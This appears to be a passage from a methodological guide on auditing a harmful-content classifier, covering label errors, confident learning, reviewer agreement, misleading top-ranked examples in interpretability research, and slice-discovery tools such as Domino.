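| | Message | Score | Old label | New judgment | Kind of error |
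|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Shut up, you idiot." | 0.98 | Harmless | Harmful | Wrong label |
| 2 | "You're an idiot and nobody wants you here." | 0.96 | Harmful | Harmful | None |
| 3 | "I'm such an idiot, I left my keys on the bus again." | 0.91 | Harmless | Harmless | Wrong cue |
| 4 | "This idiot printer has jammed again." | 0.84 | Harmless | Harmless | Wrong cue |
| 5 | "Whoever wrote this timetable is an idiot." | 0.53 | Harmless | Unclear | Unclear policy |
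| 6 | "Whoever wrote this timetable has never caught a bus." | 0.44 | Harmless | Harmless | None |
| 7 | "Nobody here likes you. Stop coming." | 0.21 | Harmful | Harmful | Wrong cue |
| 8 | "Nice work, genius." | 0.03 | Harmful | Harmless alone, harmful as a reply to someone's mistake | Missing context |

Message 1 appears as the worst false positive in the table only because its old label is wrong; the classifier's score is right. The correct label for message 5 depends on whether the policy protects an unnamed person. That leaves messages 3, 4 and 7 as evidence about which cues the classifier responds to.

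One hypothesis is that the word "idiot" is enough to bring a harmless message to 0.5 or above, whatever else the message says. This is better than "the classifier doesn't understand insults", which fits almost any score. Messages 3 and 4 fit the "idiot" hypothesis, but both are also complaints. Complaining may therefore be what raises the score, and "idiot" may just be common in complaints. Message 6 gives this second hypothesis some support, since it contains no insulting word and still scores 0.44.

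Two new messages would help separate the hypotheses. "The idiot's guide to baking was a lovely present" contains the word without a complaint, and "The printer has jammed again and I'm fed up" is a complaint without the word. If only the baking message reaches 0.5, the result favours the first hypothesis. If only the printer message does, it favours the rival. If neither does, the classifier may need both cues together, and if both do, either cue may be enough. The investigator should write these predictions down before submitting the messages, and should use several messages of each kind because one odd score is weak evidence. The section "How can a guess about the classifier be tested?" covers how to design such tests.

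Message 7 needs a separate hypothesis. Perhaps the classifier misses messages that exclude someone without using an insulting word, or perhaps it misses short messages in general. Scoring more messages that exclude someone without an insult, some short and some long, would show which hypothesis is closer to the truth.

### Why the most confident errors are often wrong labels

When a score and a label strongly disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A good classifier makes few confident mistakes, so labelling mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose people labelled all 1,000,000 messages in the example and mislabelled 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones as harmful. About 998 of the 998,300 harmless messages that the classifier left unflagged would then look like misses, alongside the 300 real ones, so more than three-quarters of the apparent misses would be labelling mistakes. The section "How many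 harmful cases were missed?" covers the effect on estimated recall.

Labels in real collections can be nearly as unreliable. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) found 46 labelling errors in a review of 100 false positives and 6 missed cases. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023), where the task was to mark the toxic words within a message, found doubtful labels in 40.9% of the sampled errors on one dataset and 23.5% on another.

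Correcting these labels can change the results a lot. ChatGPT's measured precision on the GitHub comments was 49%. At least 40 of the 46 labelling errors must have been among the false positives, and counting those flags as correct would raise precision to about 70%. But some comments on which ChatGPT and the labels agreed probably had wrong labels too. If reviewers re-read only the apparent errors, their corrections can only improve the classifier's measured performance. They should therefore also re-read a random sample of apparently correct decisions, without being told which are which.

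### Ranking suspect labels with confident learning

When a collection is too large to re-read, software can pick out the labels most likely to be wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method. It needs a model's probabilities for items the model didn't train on, because a model can memorise wrong labels in its training data. These probabilities usually come from cross-validation, which splits the collection into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others.

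The method then calculates an average for each class j:

t_j = average probability of class j among the items labelled j

An item not labelled j becomes a suspect if its probability for class j is at least t_j. If it passes this test for several classes, the method chooses the most probable one. Suppose messages labelled harmful have an average harm probability of 0.70, and messages labelled harmless have an average harmless probability of 0.98.

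| Label | Probability of harm | Probability of harmless | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes, because 0.95 is at least 0.70 |
| Harmless | 0.60 | 0.40 | No, because 0.60 is below 0.70 |
| Harmful | 0.30 | 0.70 | No, because 0.70 is below 0.98 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | 0.99 | Yes, because 0.99 is at least 0.98 |

A simple rule that flagged every label with a model probability below 0.5 would have listed all four. Using class averages allows for a model that is generally more confident about one class than another. Reviewers can then rank the suspect labels by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label, and start with the most negative. The last message in the table has a margin of −0.98 and the first has −0.90.

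The method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on an item's true class. This is doubtful in moderation, because people probably mislabel sarcasm more often than open threats. Using the scores of the classifier under investigation is also risky. If the classifier gives every self-mocking use of "idiot" a score of 0.9, the method will list the correct labels on those items as suspected mistakes, so people still have to check the list.

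Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. They showed each suspect (or, in the two largest sets, a random sample of suspects) to five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspects they checked, which put the share of wrong labels at 3.3% or more. The true share could be higher because nobody checked the items the method hadn't listed.

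The success rate varied widely. Workers confirmed 82 of 93 suspects in 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts, but only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10, a set of small images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the method's suspects in CIFAR-10 didn't match the errors that people recognised. Some of the confirmed "errors" had no clear answer. Of the 725 IMDB film reviews whose labels failed the test, 552 produced no majority for any answer, so the workers had shown only that these reviews were hard to label.

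### Label errors in AI safety datasets

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in datasets used to test guard models, by examining cases where its own system disagreed with human labels. In one dataset, a response that presented cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes was labelled safe. The paper calls this label wrong because the response breaks a published safety policy against false information. This argument is convincing only if the original labellers were supposed to follow the same policy.

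*GLiGuard* reports labelling mistakes in both directions. The hit man request was labelled safe, while "Are you doing well today?" was labelled unsafe because it inherited the label of a longer conversation. The paper concludes that the model's actual false positive rate is lower than benchmarks suggest. The examples support this, but they come from the model's apparent errors, so they don't show how many of its apparently correct decisions were scored against wrong labels.

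The largest of these efforts, *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), relabelled all 32,460 conversations it took from nine safety datasets. Three AI models from different companies labelled each conversation. They agreed on 20,133, and human annotators decided the other 12,327 (38%). That 38% is not an error rate for the old labels, because the researchers used a new set of 15 harm categories and counted a conversation as disputed even if the models agreed that it was unsafe but chose different categories. The human annotators decided only the disputed cases, so a mistake shared by all three models could have survived. None of these three papers gives an error rate comparable to the 3.3% for general test sets.

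### Double review and adjudication

In double review, two people judge each message independently before either sees the other's answer. Comparing their answers gives a measure of how repeatable the judgments are. Raw agreement is misleading when harm is rare. Two readers who each call a random 1% of messages harmful will agree about 98% of the time, nearly always on "harmless". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

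κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the two readers agreed on 99% of messages, kappa would be only about 0.5. For comparison, three annotators who labelled responses to jailbreaks for Suleymanov and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.786.

Adjudication settles disagreements between reviewers. The two reviewers can discuss each case, as they did for *Toxicity Ahead*, or a third person can decide, as with the Bluesky posts. Discussion exposes simple oversights well, but the more insistent reviewer may win. A third reader avoids that problem but may add another opinion without explaining why the first two disagreed. Either way, the team should keep the original judgments, because they show which kinds of message reviewers disagree about. Mo and colleagues gave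 their adjudicators strict definitions with standard examples and made them pass an exam before they started.

If the reviewers disagree because the policy is unclear, someone with authority over it needs to make a ruling, since neither discussion nor a casting vote will fix the problem. Asking each reviewer to name the rule and the words that decided the matter usually shows whether the policy is at fault. If one of them overlooked a word, the case is easy to settle. If both read the message the same way but interpret the rule differently, the policy is unclear. Redwood's labellers ran into this problem when their rules said that damage to robots and skeletons didn't count as injury. They had to ask about vampires, who are undead but quite human, and the Terminator, a cyborg.

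A ruling is most useful when the team writes it down with an example of what counts and one of what doesn't. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among players of romance games, does this for borderline complaints. Criticising a game's design is acceptable, but calling its developers greedy counts as toxic because it demeans them. The same distinction could settle message 5 in the worked example. After each ruling, the reviewers have to recheck similar messages they have already judged, or the labels will depend on when each message was read.

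An outside investigator usually can't ask anyone to rule on unclear messages. The best alternative is to leave them out when forming hypotheses about cues, and to calculate any results twice, counting them first as harmless and then as harmful. If 100 of the 700 false positives in the example depended on an unclear rule, precision would be 50% with those messages counted as harmless and 57% with them counted as harmful.

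## Why can the highest-scoring examples mislead?

Reading the 20 highest-scoring messages is the quickest way to get an idea of what a classifier responds to. But a description that fits all 20 can still be wrong about the classifier, because messages selected only for their extreme scores are an unusual sample.

Most research on this problem looks inside neural networks. A network turns each text or image into many internal numbers, and researchers try to work out what one of these numbers represents by looking at the items where it is highest. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes rating these items as perhaps the most common way to judge a description of an internal number. Reading a classifier's top-ranked examples is the same procedure, but not every result from this research applies to classifiers.

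### Different collections show different patterns

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, or coordinates. They ranked sentences from four collections by one coordinate at a time. For coordinate 221, the top sentences among 164,246 questions from the website Quora asked what songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described past events. Those from a sample of novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Three people who had each seen a different list could have confidently given incompatible descriptions of the coordinate.

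To see how common this was, the researchers showed pairs of annotators lists of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection a list came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or chosen at random. Some of the top-ranked lists came from random directions, which are randomly weighted mixtures of the 768 coordinates.

| Ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
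|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a real coordinate | 20 of 25 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Highest on a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Chosen at random | 4 of 29 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The annotators saw patterns about as often for random directions as for BERT's own coordinates, so a convincing pattern was not evidence that a coordinate stood for anything in particular. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With only 25 lists, the true rate for coordinates could be anywhere from about 60% to 93%, so it may differ somewhat from the rate for random directions. The gap between top-ranked and random lists, however, is much too large to be due to chance. The last row of the table also shows the danger of relying on one annotator. If the lists that the annotators disagreed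 on are included, a single annotator saw a pattern in a third of the random lists on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar numbers, which means the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the model's space, so the sentences at the far end of the same direction differ between collections. The annotators contributed too, since some reported patterns more readily than others, with rates ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 per list.

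Some patterns held in every collection. The researchers divided each collection into fifths by coordinate value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections, but chance would have produced almost none.

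Developers train a classifier's score to rise with harm, whereas nobody trained coordinate 221 to measure anything in particular. We therefore have good reason to expect a real pattern at the top of a classifier's list, and the 82% for random directions doesn't show that such lists are meaningless. But many text classifiers are built on models like BERT, so similar messages tend to get similar scores and reach the top together. The top examples also depend on the collection. The same classifier might put death threats at the top of a collection of game chat and insults to politicians at the top of a collection of news comments. "It detects threats" and "it detects political abuse" would then describe the collections as much as the classifier.

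The remedy is to rank several collections and keep only the part of the description that holds in all of them. Comparing the scores themselves also matters, because every collection has a top 20, even one in which nothing scores above 0.1.

### The top of the list is far from the threshold

In the example, the 20 highest-scoring messages are 1.4% of the flagged ones. They could all be death threats that score above 0.99, while most of the other 1,380 are mild insults that score between 0.5 and 0.8. An investigator who read only those 20 might conclude that the classifier detects threats, when most of the messages the service acts on are mild insults. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would make no difference to the threats but might let hundreds of mild insults through, so anyone choosing a threshold should read the messages near it.

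Moving a little way down the list doesn't help much. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates descriptions of internal features, takes its examples from the 1,000 highest-scoring texts instead of only the very highest, to avoid outliers. Those 1,000 texts are still the top 0.001% of its data. The same share of the invented collection of a million messages would be ten messages.

Reading only a classifier's 20 highest-scoring examples also won't reveal the harmful messages it misses. Shi and colleagues describe an internal feature that was active for words beginning with S, but not for "short". All of its top examples could begin with S, and a reader would still not learn about the exception.

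Checking a description against the top examples is a weak test because it measures only what share of high-scoring items fit the description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that this is equivalent to measuring recall alone, where the description is the classifier and the high-scoring items are the ones it should find. A description as broad as "is written in English" could fit every high-scoring item and pass. To detect a description that is too broad, the investigator also has to search the random messages from each score band for low-scoring ones that fit it.

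### Copies and ties can fill the list

An investigator can find the near-copies that the reading procedure removes by ignoring capitals, punctuation, links and numbers, then grouping messages that share most of their three-word sequences. It is best to read one message from each group but record the group's size, because every copy counts when measuring precision. Copies can also occur across datasets. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) removes duplicates across its three datasets before describing an internal unit from at most five examples, where one repeat would be at least a fifth of the evidence.

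Ties among the highest scores are harder to notice. Suppose a classifier rounds its scores to two decimals and 90 messages score 1.00. Sorting software often leaves tied items in the order in which they were stored, so the "top 20" may be the 20 oldest, perhaps all from one evening's argument. The investigator should instead draw 20 of the 90 at random, twice. The two draws will share four or five messages on average, so a pattern that appears in both is probably typical of all 90.

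A few strange items can also reach the top under many different scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring sentences in the Quora collection for each of 768 coordinates in BERT, and the most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of the 7,680 places. One question, about a line in a rap song, was in the top ten for 56 coordinates. A classifier with several categories might similarly give the same garbled message its highest score for both hate and violence. Comparing the categories' top lists reveals such messages, which are weak evidence about any one category. Removing them does not fully solve the problem, because the illusory patterns in BERT persisted after the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of sentences.

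### A common feature may be common everywhere

Suppose 13 of the top 20 messages contain "you" and 8 contain "idiot". Like patterns among errors, these counts need a comparison. Software can count words in all 1,000,000 messages without anybody reading them, and might give these results:

| Word | Flagged messages with it (of 1,400) | Unflagged messages with it (of 998,600) | Share flagged with the word | Share flagged without it |
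|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you" | 910 (65%) | 599,090 (60%) | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| "idiot" | 560 (40%) | 1,440 (0.14%) | 28% | 0.08% |

"You" is common in flagged messages but almost as common in the rest, so it barely helps predict a message's score. The classifier flags messages containing "idiot" more than 300 times as often as messages without it.

The counts also show that the previous section's hypothesis, that "idiot" is enough to bring a harmless message to 0.5 or above, is wrong. There are 1,440 unflagged messages with the word. The classifier missed only 300 harmful messages in total, so at least 1,140 of these are harmless. The word may raise the score, but often not to 0.5. Reading the top 20 could not have revealed this, because all 20 are flagged.

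Low-scoring messages that resemble the high-scoring ones are sometimes a better comparison than random messages. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many features, each active on few texts. They point out that random inactive texts are too varied to show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context. Suppose a classifier gives high scores to threats to shoot someone. Hardly any random messages contain "shoot", so "mentions shooting" and "threatens to shoot someone" would both separate high scores from random messages almost perfectly. Low-scoring messages about photo shoots and penalty shoot-outs would show that the second description fits better. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*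 (2026) tests each description against random texts and against a harder set, in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active.

A reader who checks enough features will find some that are common in the high-scoring messages only by chance. If 1,000 words each appear in a tenth of all messages, about 11 of them will appear in at least six of 20 randomly chosen messages. Counting those words again in a fresh set of high-scoring messages rules out most of these coincidences.

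### Features that occur together

If the top 20 messages are all short, insult someone and use the word "you", the classifier could be responding to any one of these features, any two together or all three. These seven explanations fit the list equally well, and reading more of it won't help if the features keep occurring together, as with "idiot" and complaints in the previous section. The shared feature may even have nothing to do with the score. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that a sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top sentences for a coordinate can share a concept that the coordinate doesn't represent.

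Messages from the rest of the score range sometimes have some of the features without the others. Long insults and short friendly messages containing "you" are easy to find among a million messages, and their scores help narrow down which features the classifier responds to. If the collection has no suitable messages, the investigator has to write some (see "How can a guess about the classifier be tested?").

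### Extreme scores are partly luck

Some classifiers return a slightly different score when someone submits the same message again. A message at the top of a very long list has usually had some luck as well as a high underlying score, so its second score tends to be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected second score is:

average score + r × (first score − average score)

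Here r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between messages. Suppose r is 0.8 and the average log-odds are −5.4. A message that first scored 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, which is 10 above the average. On a second attempt, its expected log-odds are 8 above the average, or 2.6, which corresponds to a score of 0.93. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve exactly, so the drop may be larger or smaller. A reader who doesn't expect this drop may invent a reason for a score of 0.99 that was partly noise.

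The effect can make a ranking almost worthless. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe internal features, and used four measures of how well the descriptions matched the features' activity. They then repeated the process with different random examples from the same collection. On three of the four measures, the ten best features in one run overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores were fairly stable, so the averages alone would not have revealed the problem.

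van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring before relying on a ranking. They treat r below 0.5 as poor, and want the top lists from two runs to overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. The second standard is too lenient for a list of 20 from a million messages, because the overlap expected by chance is practically zero. It is more useful to rescore the top few hundred messages and see how many of the original 20 are still in the top 20.

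A classifier that always gives the same text the same score will pass this check automatically. Its scores can still depend on chance differences in wording, since "ur an idiot!!" and "You are an idiot." may get different scores. Scoring a few rewordings of each top message shows whether its position depends on such details. Choosing extreme cases also picks out errors, as with the wrong labels among the most confident ones in the previous section.

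### When somebody arranges the examples

Someone could also mislead the investigator deliberately. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this for feature visualisation, which generates artificial images that strongly activate a part of an image-recognition network. The researchers altered networks so that these images were unrelated to what the network normally responded to. In one case, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, so the change would have been hard to notice in normal use.

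This is indirect evidence about ranked messages, because the misleading images were artificial. A list of real messages sorted by their actual scores is harder to manipulate in this way. But a company that wants to make its classifier look good could more simply publish the top examples from a collection it has chosen. Investigators should therefore rank messages they have gathered themselves, and check that any description based on the top-scoring messages also holds for ordinary ones.

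### Comparing the list with random ones

If readers can find patterns in almost any list, an investigator needs to know how often they would find equally good ones in lists unrelated to the classifier. There are two easy ways to make such lists.

The first control is to shuffle the scores among the messages and take the new top 20, which is the same as picking 20 messages at random. A score would beat this control merely by putting similar messages together, because annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random lists in the BERT experiment.

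A stricter control is to score the messages along a random direction. The investigator uses a public embedding model, which turns each message into numbers so that similar messages get similar numbers. Adding up a message's numbers with random weights gives it a meaningless score, yet the 20 messages that score highest will often have something in common. The investigator should mix several of these lists with the classifier's real top 20 and have readers describe each list without knowing which is which.

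For each description, a reader who hasn't seen the lists then uses it to guess which message has the higher classifier score in each of 100 pairs of new messages. Suppose the description from the real list leads to 80 correct guesses, and the best of 19 descriptions from random directions leads to 65. If the real list were no better than the others, it would come first only 1 time in 20. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using the same logic for explanations of neural networks in general, by applying the explanation method many times to randomised models or shuffled labels and checking whether the real explanation fits better than the random ones.

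The choice of control makes a large difference, because a tool that easily beats a weak control may barely beat a stronger one. Shi and colleagues report that descriptions of features from a trained sparse autoencoder scored 0.90 on an automatic test, and descriptions from one whose directions stayed random scored 0.87. Paulo and colleagues used a weaker control, a sparse autoencoder left entirely random. Its descriptions had a median accuracy of about 55% on one test, compared with 76% for a trained one.

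### Does reading across the range give better descriptions?

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 machine learning conference paper by Paulo and colleagues. For each of more than 500 internal features, a language model read short texts on which the feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. A language model then used the description to tell active texts from inactive ones. The test contained 100 of each, with ten active texts from each tenth of the activation range. Descriptions based only on the most strongly active texts were less accurate on average than those based on texts from the whole range, because they were worse at recognising weakly active texts, although they were better at ruling out inactive ones. Choosing active texts at random worked about as well as taking equal numbers from each part of the range.

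One feature was active on "buffer" in chemistry and computing, but also on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. The description based on its top texts mentioned only buffers and was 80% accurate on one test and 74% on another. The description based on texts from the whole range included the other words and was 95% and 93% accurate. For another feature, the result was the opposite. Its top texts were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them was 89% accurate on both tests. The description based on texts from the whole range was a vague sentence about prepositions and articles. It was 57% and 54% accurate, hardly better than guessing.

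The average over 500 features is stronger evidence than either example. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, in the same two kinds of test, individual features' scores varied a lot with the random choice of examples, even when the averages were steady. The average difference would have disappeared if Paulo and colleagues had tested the descriptions only on top texts, because top-only descriptions fit those texts best.

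*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding test. A language model writes a description of each feature from documents in every band of the feature's activity, plus some on which it is inactive. The model then predicts which band other documents came from. An investigator could test a description of a classifier in the same way, by asking a colleague to use it to sort 50 unscored messages into score bands.

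The food example shows that one sentence can't always cover the whole range. It may then be better to describe each band separately. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, mention an earlier method that does this by dividing an internal unit's range into five parts.

A sample can cover the range of scores without giving every item an equal chance of selection. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well descriptions of units in image networks matched the units' activity over all images. Most of the concepts were rare, so a small random sample often contained no examples of them. They gave an image a higher chance of selection if the unit was strongly active and an automatic labeller marked the concept as present, then weighted the results to correct for the unequal chances. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than simple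 random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Choosing images by the unit's activity alone was less efficient, but still clearly better than random sampling.

High-scoring items are therefore worth reading, as long as they are not the only ones. Sorting by score finds 20 flagged messages in seconds, whereas a thousand random messages from the example would include only one or two. As the food feature shows, top examples can also make an idea obvious when a broader sample would hide it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines the two approaches by basing each description on up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the active range. An investigator working with messages can read the top 20, write down a guess about the classifier's behaviour, and use it to predict which messages from the other bands score high before looking at their scores.

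## Can software propose the hypotheses?

Software can read thousands of messages and suggest what the errors, or the high-scoring messages, have in common. One approach, slice discovery, looks for groups of similar messages (slices) on which the classifier does badly, so it needs labels. Another gives a language model two sets of messages, such as flagged and unflagged ones, and asks how they differ. This can work from scores alone. Both approaches produce many plausible but wrong descriptions, so the investigator has to check each description on messages the software hasn't used.

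### How Domino finds and names slices

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a slice discovery method with three steps.

1. Embed: a pretrained embedding model turns each item into a list of numbers.
2. Slice: a statistical model divides the items into groups, using these numbers, the correct labels and the classifier's predictions.
3. Describe: the software compares each group with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest one.

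The second step uses a mixture model, which assumes that every item belongs to one slice. Within a slice, the embeddings follow a bell curve around a central point, and each label and each prediction has its own probability. The software looks for the slices that maximise this total:

Σ over items of log [ Σ over slices of P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ ]

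When γ is 0, the method groups similar items without using the labels or predictions, so it would probably put missed sarcastic insults in the same slice as friendly sarcasm. A higher γ favours slices with a single type of outcome, such as harmful messages that the classifier didn't flag.

Domino names a slice by taking the slice's average embedding, subtracting the average for its most common class, and finding the phrase closest to the result. For a slice of missed insults, the subtraction removes what harmful messages have in common, so the closest phrase is more likely to be "sarcasm" than "insult". Images require a model such as CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in the same space, but a single text embedding model can handle both messages and phrases.

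### How often Domino finds a known slice

To test Domino, the researchers built 1,235 settings, each with a known group on which the classifier did badly. In some, the group was rare in the training data. In others, it had many wrong labels, or the classifier had learned to rely on something that usually accompanied the right answer. Domino found the known group in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On ordinary photographs, its first choice of phrase to describe the group was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of group. The right name was among its top ten phrases about half the time.

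These settings used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, but no text, so Domino's success rate on messages could be quite different. Two of the detailed results are still useful for investigating a content classifier.

Outsiders may lose little by not seeing inside the classifier. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested real classifiers on photographs and measured the share of each slice's top ten items that belonged to the known group. On average, that share was nearly 15 percentage points higher with embeddings from separate pretrained models than with the classifier's own internal numbers.

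When a classifier relied on a misleading cue, simply sorting photographs into true positives, false positives, missed cases and true negatives worked better than Domino's mixture model. This is probably because such a cue causes most of the errors of one type, so those errors need little further sorting. Reliance on a word such as "idiot" is the same kind of problem, so the investigator should read the false positives and the missed cases as two separate lists before trying a more complex method.

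### Searching for one bad region at a time

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, take a different approach. Instead of dividing up the whole collection, their method searches for one region where the classifier's average loss is high. Loss is a penalty that grows as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Each item gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre of the region:

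weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

The software adjusts the region's centre and τ, which controls how narrow the region is, to maximise the weighted average loss. The weights must sum to at least a chosen minimum, or the region would shrink to a few extreme errors. After finding one region, the software reduces the losses there and searches again.

The method found a weakness in a classifier that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. One region contained reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently called negative because it had learned only from English. The individual reviews with the highest loss were nearly all mislabelled, so reading the worst errors would not have revealed the problem.

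Spotlight uses the numbers in the classifier's final layer, which an outsider can't see. An investigator could substitute a public embedding model, and the Domino results suggest that this might work. Rare harm is a bigger obstacle. The researchers set the minimum region size for text at 5% of the collection, after finding that much smaller regions had no visible theme. In the example, 5% is 50,000 messages, but the classifier makes only 1,000 errors, so it would be right about at least 98% of the messages in the region. The method would work better on a labelled collection of harmful messages, in which misses are common.

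### Do people form correct hypotheses from slices?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students. They trained a model to recognise objects in photographs and analysed its results for aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli using two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, and a baseline that picked errors at random. Every image contained the object in question, so every error was a miss.

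Each student saw 12 slices, with up to 20 images from each, and described a group that the model did badly on. The students didn't know which method had produced each slice. The researchers then gathered new images that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

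| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Average images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| All three | 51% | |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino's 73% is compatible with its 36% in the earlier benchmark, because a student could be right about a real weakness that isn't the one the benchmark's designers had in mind.

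The most important result for an investigator is that hypotheses matching most of the images in a slice were no more likely to be correct than average. Among the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the software picks out the errors within a group and leaves out the successes.

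For example, suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful messages are about football and the invented classifier misses 30 of them. Software that looks for similar errors could put those 30 messages in one slice, which would make the classifier look unusually bad at football abuse, even though its overall miss rate is also 30%. An investigator should therefore search for other harmful messages that fit the slice's description and check how many the classifier caught, which here would be 70.

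People also described the same slice differently. The three students who looked at each slice from Domino and PlaneSpot gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, and three different descriptions for 30%. A team can use this disagreement by having several people describe each slice separately, then testing all the descriptions.

### Newer slice discovery methods

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studies toxicity classification, which is much closer to content moderation. The software groups errors that probably belong together, and a person confirms whether selected examples share the same pattern. Selecting the examples whose slice membership was most uncertain worked best. On several slices, this method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels for slice membership. The researchers defined the slices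 in advance, so the results show that the method can find more examples of a known pattern with few labels, but are weaker evidence that it can find an unexpected pattern.

*GH-ESD* (2025) looks for errors in object detection, starting with possible explanations instead of clusters. A language model suggests kinds of failure, and a second model that handles both images and text checks whether they appear in particular parts of the pictures. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also works on images and groups errors into slices by recognisable concepts. Its main test rewards slices drawn mostly from a single known group of errors, which can favour many small slices over a few large ones. Small slices may separate causes that a larger one would combine, but they also give the investigator more descriptions to check.

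### Asking a language model how two sets differ

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses two models, a proposer and a verifier, to describe how two sets of texts differ. The proposer, a version of GPT-3, read five texts from each set and completed a sentence about how they differed. Repeating this with different texts produced 60 candidate descriptions. The verifier, a smaller model, then read 400 random pairs, each with one text from each set, and judged which text fitted each description better. The software ranked the descriptions by how often the verifier chose the text from the set they were meant to describe.

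Word counts from the previous section illustrate this ranking. "Idiot" appears in 40% of flagged messages and 0.14% of unflagged ones. If ties count as half correct, the description "contains the word idiot" would identify the flagged message in about 70% of pairs. "Contains the word you" would do so in 52.5% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers tested the software on 54 pairs of text sets that people had already described. They counted a success if at least one of the software's top five descriptions was close to a human one. A smaller GPT-3 model succeeded 7% of the time without special training or a verifier, and 31% with a verifier. Training the proposer for the task raised this to 61%, and using a larger model raised it to 76%.

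The software also reported that the spam in a well-known collection of spam texts contained more hyperlinks, which is a misleading cue. To see whether a classifier trained on the collection had learned this cue, Zhong and colleagues gave it ten of their own research messages containing links. It classified all ten as spam, but none of them once the links were removed. The language model had suggested the cue, but it took this test to show that the cue affected the classifier. The section "How can a guess about the classifier be tested?" covers such tests.

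### Telling the model what to look for

Two sets of messages usually differ in many ways, most of them uninteresting. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore added a written goal to the proposer's instructions. Their system, D5, scores a description by its validity:

validity = share of set A that fits the description − share of set B that fits it

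The researchers tested D5 on 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each, the two sets differed in a way that mattered to the goal and in a more obvious way that didn't. One set might be about sport and the other about art, for example, while one was in English and the other in French. These are the results with GPT-4 as the proposer:

| | With the goal | Without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Best description according to the validator | 27% correct | 15% correct |
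| Random description from the proposer | 8% correct | 5% correct |

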